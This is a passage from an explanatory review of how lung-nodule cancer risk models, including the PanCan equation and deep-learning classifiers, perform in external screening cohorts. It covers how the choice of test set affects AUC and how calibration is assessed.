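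The nodules came from LUSI, the German screening trial. Its radiologists traced 54 of the 56 cancers found by screening to one or more specific nodules. The researchers excluded calcified nodules, probable lymph nodes and cancers not linked to a nodule, which left 3,903 nodules in 1,159 people. Of these nodules, 2,883 appeared on a baseline scan.

The table shows each model's AUC at baseline and the average risk it predicted for nodules of each size. The third row gives the share of nodules that proved malignant.

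| | AUC | Under 5 mm | 5 to under 8 mm | 8 to 10 mm | Over 10 mm | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodules | | 1,820 | 868 | 110 | 85 | 2,883 |
| Malignant nodules | | 1 | 6 | 7 | 18 | 32 |
| **Observed cancer rate** | | **0.05%** | **0.69%** | **6.4%** | **21.2%** | **1.1%** |
| PanCan-1b | 0.93 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 4.6% | 18.6% | 1.2% |
| PanCan-2b | 0.94 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 14.7% | 1.0% |
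| PanCan-MD | 0.94 | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 12.9% | 0.6% |
| PanCan-VOL | 0.94 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 11.9% | 0.7% |
| UKLS | 0.58 | 1.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 6.8% | 1.8% |
| Mayo Clinic | 0.89 | 5.9% | 7.4% | 10.6% | 29.1% | 7.2% |
| Veterans Affairs | 0.84 | 20.7% | 23.6% | 29.7% | 48.9% | 22.8% |
| Peking University | 0.87 | 24.5% | 27.6% | 34.8% | 52.3% | 26.6% |

(The paper prints the AUC of PanCan-VOL once as 0.90 and once as 0.94. Its confidence interval is 0.90 to 0.98 both times, so 0.94 is almost certainly right.)

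All four PanCan versions ranked the German nodules about as well as the Canadian ones. The German data did not include family history, so version 2b ran without one of its nine inputs, but it still matched the others. Measuring volume or mean diameter instead of the longest diameter made no difference to the ranking. These AUCs are imprecise because there were only 32 cancers. The confidence interval for 2b runs from 0.89 to 0.99 and overlaps those of the three hospital models.

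The researchers also fitted their own model to the German data. After they removed variables that did not improve it, the model used age, years since quitting smoking, bronchitis, and the nodule's mean diameter, location and spiculation. Its AUC at baseline was 0.90, or 0.88 after correction for testing it on the data used to fit it. The Canadian equation did at least as well on the German nodules, presumably because the 63 malignant nodules across all rounds were too few to estimate the new model's weights well.

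### Why the UK model failed

The UKLS model ranked nodules little better than chance in LUSI, although it came from a screening trial of about the same size. The table shows part of the reason. From the smallest nodules to the largest, the observed cancer rate rose almost 400-fold, while the average predicted risk rose about 70-fold with PanCan-2b and less than fivefold with the UKLS model. Size is the best single predictor of malignancy, but other terms in the UKLS equation outweighed it in the LUSI data.

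González Maldonado and colleagues traced the problem to variables that meant different things in the two trials or were much more common in one of them. They give diagnoses of lung disease and nodule type as examples of variables that are hard to standardise. A model that includes a diagnosis adds the same amount to the score of everyone who has it, so if doctors in one country make that diagnosis much more readily, many people with harmless nodules will score higher than people with cancer. Nodule size in millimetres is comparable between Heidelberg and Liverpool, apart from differences in how readers and software measure it.

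When the researchers dropped the poorly matching variables, the AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.89). They chose which variables to drop after comparing the two trials, so the result is a new model that has not been externally validated. It still ranked nodules less well than the three hospital equations.

### Good ranking with the wrong risks

The Veterans Affairs model ranked the German nodules fairly well, but it predicted cancer in 22.8% of them, or about 657 nodules, when only 32 were malignant. For nodules under 5 mm, it predicted a risk of about one in five, but only one in 1,820 was malignant. The three hospital equations were developed using patients whose nodules were larger and much more often cancerous. Their weights still put the screening nodules in roughly the right order, but the predicted risks reflect the higher cancer rate in those patients.

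The two older PanCan versions were close, with PanCan-1b predicting about 35 cancers and PanCan-2b about 29. PanCan-MD and PanCan-VOL predicted roughly 17 and 20. PanCan-1b and PanCan-2b passed both formal calibration tests, PanCan-MD failed both, and PanCan-VOL passed only one. The UKLS model also passed one, even though it ranked nodules hardly better than chance. With so few cancers, passing such a test is weak evidence of good calibration.

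A model can also have similar AUCs in two trials but different sensitivity and specificity at the same threshold. At a threshold of 5%, PanCan-2b identified 69% of the cancers and correctly classified 97% of the benign nodules in the German trial, while White and colleagues reported 93% and 89% for the NLST. The NLST nodules evidently had higher scores, so a larger share of both cancers and benign nodules exceeded 5%. One likely reason is spiculation, which readers recorded in 13% of Winter and colleagues' NLST nodules and 3% of the German baseline nodules.

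### Nodules that first appear at follow-up

LUSI participants returned for up to four more yearly scans, which showed 1,020 nodules that radiologists had not seen before. Of these, 31 (3.0%) were malignant, nearly three times the baseline rate. None of the eight models was acceptably calibrated on these 1,020 nodules.

| | First seen at baseline | First seen at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer rate, nodules under 8 mm | 0.3% | 0.8% |
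| Cancer rate, nodules of 8 mm or more | 12.8% | 8.6% |
| Median diameter, benign | 4.3 mm | 5.9 mm |
| Median diameter, malignant | 10.6 mm | 11.6 mm |
| Spiculated, benign | 2.8% | 11.5% |
| Spiculated, malignant | 40.6% | 32.3% |

The change in the cancer rates makes sense. A 6 mm nodule on a baseline scan may be a scar that is twenty years old, but one that was absent a year earlier has reached that size within the year, so it is more worrying. A large new nodule can be an infection, which also develops quickly. An equation fitted to baseline scans cannot account for how recently a nodule appeared. However, the rates are based on few cancers, and the confidence intervals for the two rounds overlap.

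The models also rank nodules less accurately at follow-up, because the two strongest predictors, size and spiculation, become weaker. Benign nodules were closer in size to malignant ones at follow-up than at baseline. Spiculation was about 14 times as common in malignant nodules as in benign ones at baseline, but less than three times as common at follow-up.

It is unclear how much the PanCan model's AUC fell, because González Maldonado and colleagues write that discrimination was lower at follow-up for every model except the UKLS one, but then list the baseline AUCs again. The paper does show the drop for two other models, with the AUC falling from 0.90 to 0.81 for their own German model and from 0.79 to 0.60 for the trimmed UKLS model.

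### The Radboud classifier's first external test

The Danish trial was also the first external test of the Radboud classifier. In *Deep Learning for Malignancy Risk Estimation of Pulmonary Nodules*, its developers ran it on 883 Danish nodules, 65 of them malignant, from scans made between 2004 and 2010. Its AUC was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.96), compared with 0.90 (0.86 to 0.93) for the PanCan model on the same nodules.

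The classifier performed at least as well on this trial as on the NLST, where its cross-validated AUC was 0.91. It is less certain that the classifier beats the equation, because the p-value for the difference was 0.046, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. The gain of 0.03 is also smaller than the spread in the PanCan model's results on this trial, which were 0.834, 0.90 and 0.932 depending on who chose the nodules. The developers also compared the classifier with four thoracic radiologists on 177 nodules, of which 59 were malignant and the rest were chosen at random. The classifier scored 0.96 and the radiologists 0.90, but with so few nodules the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.11).

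The Danish trial was also a fairly easy test. All its scans came from one type of Philips scanner with one low-dose protocol, so the result gives little evidence of how well the classifier works on scans from a mixture of machines. The Radboud researchers who ran the test also knew the Danish scans well from earlier work.

A commercial system has performed less consistently across datasets. In *Beyond Size and Growth*, Bodard, Baudot and colleagues (2025) tested software that finds nodules on its own and scores them. Most of the team worked for Median Technologies, which makes the software, and they had trained it on NLST scans. The AUC was 0.98 on 2,159 NLST patients kept out of training and 0.945 on 273 patients from elsewhere, 91 of whom had cancer.

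That second figure combines American patients, for whom the AUC was 0.969, with European patients, for whom it was 0.874. The Europeans all had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a smoking-related lung disease that often includes emphysema, and Bodard and colleagues think this is why the software did worse. But 72% of the European scans came from GE machines, compared with 8% of the American ones, so the data cannot show whether the disease, the scanner or something else about the European patients was responsible.

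### A model trained and tested on the same four studies

The validation of one radiomics model falls between internal and external. Radiomics means computing many numbers from the shape and grey levels of a nodule that someone has outlined on the scan. The researchers pooled 16,797 baseline nodules from 6,865 people in the NLST, the PanCan study, a Toronto screening programme and the Pittsburgh Lung Screening Study. They computed 2,060 features for each nodule, discarded those that were unreliable, uninformative or redundant, and fitted a logistic regression that shrinks weak weights to zero. The final model used 142 features, including some facts about the patient.

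The researchers fitted the radiomics model on 80% of the participants and tested it on the other 20%. Its AUC was 0.930 (95% confidence interval 0.901 to 0.957), compared with 0.868 (0.847 to 0.888) for the PanCan model. The ratio of predicted to observed cancers was 1.02 for the radiomics model and 1.25 for the PanCan model.

The four cohorts, from two countries, are more varied than a single trial, and no participant was in both the training and test sets. But the random split put people from all four studies in both sets, so the model could score well by using patterns specific to those studies' scanners or ways of outlining nodules. The good calibration is even weaker evidence of how the model would perform elsewhere, because a random fifth of a cohort has nearly the same cancer rate as the rest. The researchers could have validated the model externally with the same data by fitting it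 on three studies, testing it on the fourth, and repeating this until each study had served as the test.

The comparison isn't entirely unfair to the PanCan model, which also had some advantage because the PanCan study was one of the four pooled studies.

### From the NLST to Duke

Two recent tests applied models trained on the NLST to patients in the Duke programme, who came for routine screening rather than a trial. The two tests gave quite different results.

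In *Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker for lung nodule malignancy prediction*, Zhuang, Tabatabaei and colleagues (2025) adapted CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained to match photographs with captions. They used 1,261 NLST nodules that radiologists had described in detail, setting aside a fifth of the patients for testing, and added 2,625 nodules from LIDC, a public American collection. A language model turned the radiologists' descriptions into short reports, and the network learned both to match each nodule's image with its report and to predict cancer within a year. The trained network takes only the scan and the nodule's position as input.

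| Model | Held-out NLST patients (188, with 43 cancers) | Duke patients (856, with 94 cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues' model | 0.901 (0.843 to 0.950) | 0.861 (0.820 to 0.897) |
| DeepLungIPN | 0.862 (0.794 to 0.920) | 0.851 (0.803 to 0.894) |
| Sybil | not tested | 0.797 (0.742 to 0.848) |

The new model's AUC was 0.04 lower at Duke than on the NLST, which could be chance given the wide confidence intervals. DeepLungIPN, a classifier that combines images with clinical data, had almost no drop, but its developers had trained it on a separate collection of 1,284 cases, so the NLST was external data for it too. It also failed to process some scans. Sybil did worst. Zhuang and colleagues did not test it on the held-out NLST patients because its developers had trained it on NLST scans, but its published one-year AUC on the NLST is 0.92. They left the Radboud classifier out of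 the Duke comparison because running it meant sending the scans to a public cloud service.

The gap between the models looks larger at the high sensitivity that a screening programme needs. To catch about nine in ten of the Duke cancers, Zhuang and colleagues' model would flag 38% of the patients without cancer, compared with 48% for DeepLungIPN and 58% for Sybil.

The radiologists' descriptions seem to have helped. When Zhuang and colleagues trained the same image network without them, its average AUC at Duke was 0.798, compared with 0.852 for versions trained with them. On the NLST, the AUC was 0.812 without the descriptions and 0.889 with them.

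Results were much less encouraging in *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* (Tushar, Adamo and Rubin, 2026). The researchers used two foundation models, which are large networks trained on many scans so that they can be reused for new tasks. One was trained on whole CT scans and the other on lesions. Each converts a nodule into a long list of numbers. The researchers used those numbers to estimate eight features that radiologists look for, such as spikes and lobes, and then predicted cancer from the eight estimates and the nodule's size. They trained the prediction step on 5,302 NLST nodules and tested it on 581 others and on all 2,487 Duke nodules, 264 of which were malignant.

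| What the prediction uses | AUC, held-out NLST nodules | AUC, Duke nodules |
|---|---|---|
| Nodule size alone | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Size and eight features, whole-scan network | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Size and eight features, lesion network | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Raw numbers only, whole-scan network | lower than with size | 0.60 |
| Raw numbers only, lesion network | lower than with size | 0.67 |

Ranking nodules by size alone worsened as much as the models' rankings did. Diameter has no weights that could overfit to NLST scanners, so the decline must come from the Duke nodules or from how people measured and labelled them. Zhuang and colleagues point out, for example, that an algorithm found the Duke nodules and that a few are not nodules, although people checked some of them.

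Tushar and colleagues report a median nodule size of 5.4 mm at Duke and 6.0 mm in their NLST set, so the Duke nodules are not larger overall. *NodMAISI* reports a Duke average of 12.3 mm, and the discrepancy may reflect a different way of measuring.

Predictions that used only the raw image features did worse at Duke than measuring nodule size, so the features alone did not carry over well in this case. However, these networks were frozen, meaning that the researchers did not adjust them for the task, unlike Zhuang and colleagues, who adjusted theirs.

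That may be part of why one team got 0.86 at Duke and the other 0.73, but the teams also set different tasks. Tushar and colleagues scored single nodules and used the malignant labels supplied with the Duke data. Zhuang and colleagues scored patients by their most suspicious nodule, counted only cancers diagnosed within a year, and excluded 757 of the 1,613 patients for having less than a year of follow-up. Cancers diagnosed within a year are usually larger on the scan than those found later, so Zhuang and colleagues' task was probably easier. Running both models, and a ranking by size alone, on the same 856 patients would show how much of the difference comes from the models.

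## How the choice of test nodules changes the AUC

An AUC measures how well a model ranks the cancers in a particular test set above the benign nodules in it. Almost any model ranks a 15 mm cancer above a 3 mm benign nodule, so a test set with thousands of tiny benign nodules produces a high AUC. If researchers replace these with benign nodules as large as the cancers, the same model's AUC falls, sometimes to little better than guessing. A test set's case mix is the sizes and types of its nodules and the patients they come from. Differences in case mix explain much of the spread in the PanCan model's published AUCs, which range from 0.834 to 0.932 in the Danish trial alone.

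### An invented example

Suppose a model scores each nodule only by its diameter. A small study finds three cancers, of 7, 11 and 18 mm, and ten benign nodules of 4 to 12 mm. That makes 30 malignant-benign pairs. The 18 mm cancer is larger than all ten benign nodules, the 11 mm cancer is larger than nine and the 7 mm cancer is larger than eight, so the AUC is 27/30, or 0.90. The other rows show how the AUC changes when the researchers choose their nodules differently.

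| Test set | Cancers (mm) | Benign nodules (mm) | Pairs ranked correctly | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nodules found | 7, 11, 18 | 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 8, 12 | 27 of 30 | 0.90 |
| Readers also record ten 2 mm specks | 7, 11, 18 | The same, plus ten of 2 mm | 57 of 60 | 0.95 |
| Only nodules of 5 to 15 mm | 7, 11 | 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 8, 12 | 11 of 14 | 0.79 |
| Two benign nodules matched to each cancer | 7, 11, 18 | 6, 8, 10, 12, 17, 19 | 9 of 18 | 0.50 |
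| Only cancers diagnosed within a year | 11, 18 | 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 8, 12 | 19 of 20 | 0.95 |

The model in every row scores nodules by size alone. Copying each cancer ten times would raise the prevalence but leave all five AUCs unchanged, because the AUC depends on which nodules are in the set, not on how many cancers there are.

If a share p of the benign nodules are specks that rank below every cancer, and the AUC on the remaining nodules is A, the overall AUC is p + (1 − p) × A. For example, if half the benign nodules are such specks and A is 0.90, the overall AUC is 0.95. Specks also shrink the differences between models. If nine in ten benign nodules were specks, two models with AUCs of 0.80 and 0.90 on the remaining nodules would have overall AUCs of 0.98 and 0.99.

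*Enhancing Cancer Prediction in Challenging Screen-Detected Incident Lung Nodules* (2022) describes an automated detection and risk system. It argues that earlier models' results may have been inflated because their test sets included nodules too small for any doctor to act on.

### One set of Danish cancers, two sets of benign nodules

The 62 Danish cancers used to measure the PanCan model's AUC of 0.932 are a real example of this. Van Riel and colleagues compared them with 120 randomly chosen benign nodules and with 118 benign nodules chosen to be closer to them in size. Eleven readers (four experienced radiologists, five trainees and two lung physicians) scored the same nodules. The cancers had a median diameter of 12 mm and a median PanCan risk of 18.5%.

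| | Random benign nodules | Size-matched benign nodules |
|---|---|---|
| Median diameter | 5 mm | 9 mm |
| Median PanCan risk | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| AUC, diameter alone | 0.918 | 0.687 |
| AUC, PanCan model (2b) | 0.932 | 0.706 |
| AUC, average of all readers | 0.910 | 0.819 |
| AUC, four experienced radiologists | 0.919 | 0.844 |

The PanCan model performed about as well as the readers on the random nodules but clearly worse on the size-matched ones. The model has a term for spiculation but none for border definition or distortion of the surrounding lung, both of which readers could use. A well-defined border appeared in 55% of the size-matched benign nodules and 16% of the cancers, and the lung looked distorted around 6% of the benign nodules and 23% of the cancers.

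Even the AUC of 0.706 is probably too high. The cancers were still 3 mm larger on average than the benign nodules, because the trial did not have enough large benign nodules for a close match. Up to 23 of the 118 benign nodules were calcified or lay against a fissure, and van Riel and colleagues gave those a risk of zero. Without them the AUC would be about 0.63.

The Radboud classifier also did worse on matched nodules, but its AUC fell less. *Deep Learning for Malignancy Risk Estimation of Pulmonary Nodules* reports that its AUC on Danish data was 0.96 against random benign nodules and 0.86 against size-matched ones. Thoracic radiologists had an AUC of 0.82 on the matched set, and the difference between them and the classifier could be due to chance (p = 0.26).

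### The pooled European test of the Radboud classifier

*External Test of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Risk* (Antonissen, Venkadesh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test on pooled baseline scans from the Danish trial, the Italian MILD trial and the Dutch-Belgian NELSON trial. The 4,146 participants had a median age of 58 and a median of 38 pack-years, and 78% were men. They had 7,614 benign and 180 malignant nodules, a malignancy rate of 2.3%.

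The researchers tested the classifier and the PanCan model on all the nodules and on two subsets. One contained only nodules of 5 to 15 mm, which are hard to diagnose and often lead to an early repeat scan, as RSNA's *Deep Learning Model Estimates Cancer Risk of Lung Nodules* (2025) explains. The other contained all 180 cancers and two size-matched benign nodules for each cancer.

| Test nodules | Malignant | Benign | Cancers counted | Classifier AUC | PanCan AUC |
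|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 180 | 7,614 | Within 1 year | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| | | | Within 2 years | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| | | | Whole screening period | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 5 to 15 mm | 129 | 2,086 | Within 1 year | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| | | | Within 2 years | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| | | | Whole screening period | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Size-matched | 180 | 360 | Whole screening period | 0.79 | 0.60 |

(The first two columns of counts give each subset's totals for the whole screening period.)

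On all nodules, the two models had nearly the same AUC. The classifier's small lead at two years is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02), but the differences at one year (p = 0.19) and over the whole period (p = 0.46) could easily be. The classifier's lead in AUC over the whole period was 0.01 on all nodules, 0.04 on nodules of 5 to 15 mm and 0.19 on the size-matched set.

The rule from the invented example accounts for the small lead on all nodules. Only 27% of the benign nodules measured 5 to 15 mm. If both models ranked the other 73% below every cancer, a lead of 0.04 on the difficult nodules would shrink to 0.04 × 0.27, or about 0.01, which is what Antonissen and colleagues found. (The agreement is partly luck, since 51 of the cancers also fell outside the 5 to 15 mm range.)

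Both models have higher AUCs over one year than over the whole period, because each extra year adds cancers that were still small on the baseline scan. A one-year AUC therefore mostly reflects how well a model ranks cancers that were already conspicuous on that scan. The NLST shows the same pattern: when Winter and colleagues lengthened the follow-up from two years to three and then four, the number of malignant nodules rose from 222 to 255 and then 260, and the PanCan model ranked the nodules less well each time.

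Antonissen and colleagues also compared false alarms at thresholds low enough to catch every cancer diagnosed within a year. The PanCan model flagged 52.6% of benign cases and the classifier flagged 31.9%, a relative drop of 39.4%. This result comes from the 5 to 15 mm subset, according to EMJ's *Deep Learning Model Boosts Accuracy of CT Lung Screening*. On that subset's 2,086 benign nodules, the classifier would raise about 430 fewer false alarms.

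The researchers almost certainly set the thresholds on the same European nodules they used to count the false alarms. The threshold that gives 100% sensitivity with the fewest false alarms equals the score of the lowest-scoring cancer, which nobody knows before seeing the outcomes. Thresholds carried over from the NLST would probably have missed at least one European cancer with one or both models.

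A screening programme has to fix its threshold in advance, and eventually a cancer will score below it. If the threshold were the lowest score among 50 cancers, the next cancer from the same population would have a 1 in 51 chance of scoring below it. Each percentage also depends on a single nodule. One unusually low-scoring cancer could account for much of the PanCan model's 47.4%, so the 39.4% reduction is less stable than the AUCs.

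The pooled test is external but not independent of the developers, because the Radboud group built the classifier and also led the test. Siemens Healthineers, which makes CT scanners, provided part of the funding.

### Adding an earlier scan

Size-matching removes the information in a nodule's current size but not in its growth, which is a strong sign of cancer. According to NELSON figures quoted by van Riel and colleagues, the risk of cancer was 0.8% for nodules whose volume took 600 days or more to double and 9.9% for those that doubled within 400 days.

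In 2023 the Radboud group published a version of its classifier that takes an earlier scan as a second input and estimates three-year malignancy risk (AuntMinnieEurope, *Using AI with prior LDCT exams improves lung nodule assessment*, 2023). The researchers trained it on 10,508 NLST nodules, 422 of them malignant, and tested it on two small matched sets with two benign nodules for every cancer.

| Test set | Nodules | Malignant | PanCan model | Classifier, one scan | Classifier, two scans |
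|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish trial | 129 | 43 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Italian trial (MILD) | 126 | 42 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The gain of 0.05 or 0.06 from adding the earlier scan is more informative than the AUCs themselves. Both versions of the classifier scored the same nodules, so case mix cannot explain the gain, and it appeared in both trials. Its size is uncertain, though, because each set had only about 40 cancers. In one published example, a 78-year-old man had a part-solid nodule that had not changed between scans. The one-scan version rated its risk as high and the two-scan version rated it as low. The nodule was benign.

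The AUC of 0.94 on the Italian nodules equals the one-scan classifier's AUC on all the pooled European nodules, but it is the better result because the Italian set had no large supply of tiny benign nodules to raise the AUC. The PanCan model's AUCs were low partly because of the matching and partly because the test nodules had earlier scans and so came from follow-up rounds, while McWilliams and colleagues built the equation for baseline scans.

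### Why one Danish trial gave four different AUCs

The PanCan model's four results from the Danish trial are based on nearly the same cancers, roughly 60 to 70, but the benign nodules differ much more. *Malignancy risk estimation of screen-detected nodules at baseline CT* (van Riel, Ciompi and colleagues, 2017) reports the AUC of 0.874 and compares the model with two sets of screening guidelines.

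| AUC | Published | Benign nodules in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.834 | 2015 | First seen in any of the five yearly rounds, without calcified nodules or those against a fissure |
| 0.874 | 2017 | Baseline only, the highest-scoring nodule from each of 549 people |
| 0.90 | 2021 | All 818 in the test set |
| 0.932 | 2017 | Baseline only, 120 picked at random |

Keeping one nodule per person makes the test harder. van Riel and colleagues started with 860 benign nodules in 549 people without cancer and kept the one with the highest PanCan risk from each person. The 311 nodules they dropped each scored no higher than the one kept from the same person, so the test lost many of its easiest comparisons. The 2021 analysis counted every nodule, which probably explains much of its higher AUC. Scoring one nodule per person is reasonable, since a doctor decides what to do with a patient and the most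 worrying nodule usually settles it, but it measures something different from scoring every nodule.

The 2015 test has the lowest AUC, probably in part because it included larger benign nodules from later rounds. It also used each person's total nodule count over all five rounds, while the equation is meant to use the count from one scan, so some people's scores came out too low.

The choice of nodules affected the AUC far more than the method of measuring them. When Van Riel and colleagues recalculated the PanCan scores with four measurements of diameter, one by hand and three by software, the AUC stayed between 0.869 and 0.880. Choosing different nodules changed it by almost 0.10, but the four analyses differ in several respects at once, so we can't tell from them how much each choice contributed.

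### Why the NLST gave 0.905 and 0.789

Winter and colleagues got an AUC of 0.905 for the PanCan model on the NLST, and Li got 0.789. Other analyses of the same trial differ even more. White and colleagues reported 0.963, while Long, Balassone and colleagues (2026) found 0.76 for the standard equation in *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence generated Brock score*.

| Analysis | Cancers | Comparison group | AUC |
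|---|---|---|---|
| White and colleagues | 116 nodules, none from cancer patients with several nodules | 4,315 benign first-round nodules | 0.963 |
| Winter and colleagues | 222 nodules, matched to a cancer by location and diagnosed within two years | 7,657 benign first-round nodules | 0.905 |
| Li | Patients with cancer, 17% of the sample | Patients with a confirmed outcome | 0.789 |
| Long and colleagues | 239 patients picked at random | 239 patients with benign nodules, picked at random | 0.76 |

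White and colleagues excluded people with several nodules only from the cancer group, which Winter and colleagues criticise as a serious selection bias.

The gap between the AUCs of 0.905 and 0.76 comes mostly from differences in the cancers. The benign groups had similar average PanCan risks, 3% in Winter and colleagues' analysis and 4.3% in Long and colleagues'. But the malignant nodules in the first analysis averaged 32%, while the patients with cancer in the second averaged only 14.4%. Winter and colleagues counted only cancers diagnosed within two years of the baseline scan, and these nodules averaged 18 mm across. Long and colleagues drew their cancer patients at random from the trial's CT group, which probably brought in more cancers that were still small on the scan. They also used each patient's highest-scoring nodule, which may not have been the malignant one.

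The effect on individual decisions would be large. At a 5% threshold, the equation correctly classified 57% of the cancers and 82% of the benign nodules in Long and colleagues' sample, compared with 93% and 89% in White and colleagues' analysis.

Li's lower AUC of 0.789 probably has a related cause. Li excluded people without a confirmed outcome, many of whom probably had small nodules that didn't need investigation. Excluding them leaves benign nodules that are harder to tell from cancer. Li also compared patients, while Winter and colleagues compared nodules. The AUC of 0.905 is therefore the better guide to how well the equation ranks all the nodules on a first scan, and 0.789 is closer to its performance among patients whose nodules have already raised some concern.

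### What a size-matched AUC is good for

A size-matched test set is a good way to find out whether a model uses anything besides size. The PanCan model's 0.60 in the European test means that its other eight inputs add little once size is out of the way. The classifier's 0.79 means that the image contains more information than the equation uses. Two examples from RSNA make this concrete. A 6.8 mm cancer in a 71-year-old man had a PanCan risk of 1.2% and a classifier risk of 15.9%. A benign 19 mm nodule in a 50-year-old woman had a PanCan risk of 32.7% and a classifier risk of 4.7%. Size alone was responsible for most of her high PanCan score, since the equation would have given her 0.5% for a 4 mm nodule with the same features. (The researchers chose both cases to show the classifier at its best.)

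Other systems reach about the same level on such nodules. *Benchmarking of AI and Radiologists for Indeterminate Lung Nodule Malignancy Risk Estimation* (Peeters, Obreja and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which teams developed systems on 6,163 NLST nodules. The organisers tested them on 156 cancers and 312 size-matched benign nodules, all 5 to 15 mm, from three European trials. On 300 of these nodules, the best system had an AUC of 0.78, and 65 radiologists averaged 0.70. The 0.78 is likely to be slightly too high, because the organisers picked the winner by its AUC on the European nodules, which included these 300.

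None of these figures predicts how a model would perform in a screening programme. A third of the nodules in a matched set are malignant, compared with 2.3% in the pooled European cohort, so a positive predictive value from the matched set would be far too high. Its specificity would be too low, because most benign nodules in a programme are much smaller than the matched ones. The AUC of 0.60 also understates the PanCan model's usefulness, because size-matching takes away its best predictor, which every real scan provides. With size available, its AUC for the same 180 cancers against all the benign nodules was 0.93.

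Performance on one kind of test set can be a poor predictor of performance on the other. Among the eleven readers in the Danish comparison, the one with the highest AUC on random nodules (0.950) had the lowest AUC on size-matched nodules (0.771).

The unmatched 5 to 15 mm subset gives the most relevant of the European results for a programme deciding whether a classifier would improve on the PanCan model, because doctors seldom act on smaller nodules and investigate most larger ones whatever the score. Over the whole screening period, the classifier's AUC was 0.04 higher than the PanCan model's on that subset, compared with 0.19 higher on matched nodules and 0.01 higher on all nodules.

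## Whether a predicted risk matches the observed cancer rate

An AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but a recall threshold such as the International Lung Screening Trial's 6% works as intended only if predicted risks match observed cancer rates. Two studies that compared them found the predicted risks too high, for the PanCan model in the NLST and for the Radboud classifier in a Dutch hospital, where about 5% of nodules scored at about 25% were cancer. Both models still ranked the nodules well.

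### Calibration intercept and slope

The crudest check compares the number of cancers a model predicts with the number doctors find. A calibration plot makes the comparison at different levels of risk. Researchers group the nodules by predicted risk and plot each group's observed cancer rate against its average predicted risk. The points lie on the diagonal if the two match.

Two numbers condense the plot. Any predicted risk converts to an index, the natural logarithm of the odds. Researchers take the nodules of a new cohort, whose outcomes they know, and fit a logistic regression with the model's index as its only input:

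log-odds of cancer = α + β × index

Here α is the calibration intercept and β is the calibration slope. If the original risks are right, the index needs no adjustment, so α = 0 and β = 1. The table shows the true cancer rate at four predicted risks when either α or β alone differs from its ideal value.

| Predicted risk | Intercept −1, slope 1 | Intercept 0, slope 0.5 | Intercept 0, slope 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
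| 1% | 0.4% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 4% | 25% | 4% |
| 50% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 60% | 67% | 89% |

With a slope of 1, an intercept below 0 means the predicted risk is too high for every nodule. At an intercept of −1, the true odds are 37% of the predicted odds. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme, so harmless-looking nodules score too low and suspicious ones too high. Overfitted models often show this pattern because they give too much weight to chance features of their development cohort. A slope above 1 means the scores are not extreme enough.

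The intercept describes the error at a predicted risk of 50%, where the index is 0. Few screening nodules score that high, so the intercept can be misleading if the slope is not 1. Researchers therefore often hold the slope at 1 and fit only the intercept, which makes the total number of predicted cancers match the number observed.

None of the three columns changes the order of the nodules, so all three models would have the same AUC as a perfectly calibrated one. In the German trial, the Veterans Affairs equation ranked the nodules fairly well but predicted about twenty times too many cancers. Conversely, a model that gave every nodule in that trial the average cancer rate as its risk would predict the right number of cancers but have an AUC of 0.5.

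Two of the four earlier PanCan validations that checked calibration used the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which compares predicted and observed cancers in groups of nodules and produces a p-value. Winter and colleagues advise against the test because it has little statistical power and is hard to interpret. The p-value also doesn't show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low, or by how much.

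### The PanCan model on 7,879 NLST nodules

Winter and colleagues tested the PanCan model on 7,879 first-round nodules in 5,018 people and found an AUC of 0.905. Of these nodules, 222 proved malignant within two years. The researchers also checked the predicted risks on the same nodules.

The calibration slope was 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.06), close to the ideal value of 1. The intercept was −0.59 (−0.81 to −0.36), so the predicted risks were too high. They averaged 4%, while 2.8% of the nodules were malignant. Allowing for rounding, the model predicted roughly 280 to 340 cancers, but there were 222. On the calibration plot, the gap between predicted and observed risk was widest at the highest scores.

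Some of the excess comes from the length of follow-up. McWilliams and colleagues followed their participants for up to 4.3 years and counted cancers found in the third and fourth years, which the main NLST analysis left out. When Winter and colleagues extended the period, the intercept moved to −0.51 at three years and −0.46 at four, with a slope of 0.90 both times. The fitted lines give these cancer rates:

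| PanCan risk | Cancer rate, two-year analysis | Cancer rate, four-year analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 6.1% | 3.7% | 5.1% |
| 30% | 20% | 23% |

Over four years, the equation is about right for a nodule scored at 1%, and the overestimate remains mainly at higher scores. The longer analysis differs from the shorter one because Winter and colleagues included only people whom the trial had followed for the whole period, which also raised the cancer rate slightly.

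The two cohorts differed in nearly everything the equation uses.

| | PanCan study | NLST |
|---|---|---|
| Nodules | 7,008 | 7,879 |
| Malignant | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Mean nodule size | 4.1 mm | 6.9 mm |
| In an upper lobe | 55.7% | 34.4% |
| Spiculated | 2.8% | 13.1% |
| People with emphysema | 60.4% | 33.1% |
| People with a family history of lung cancer | 32.4% | 23.0% |
| Women | 47.4% | 38.8% |

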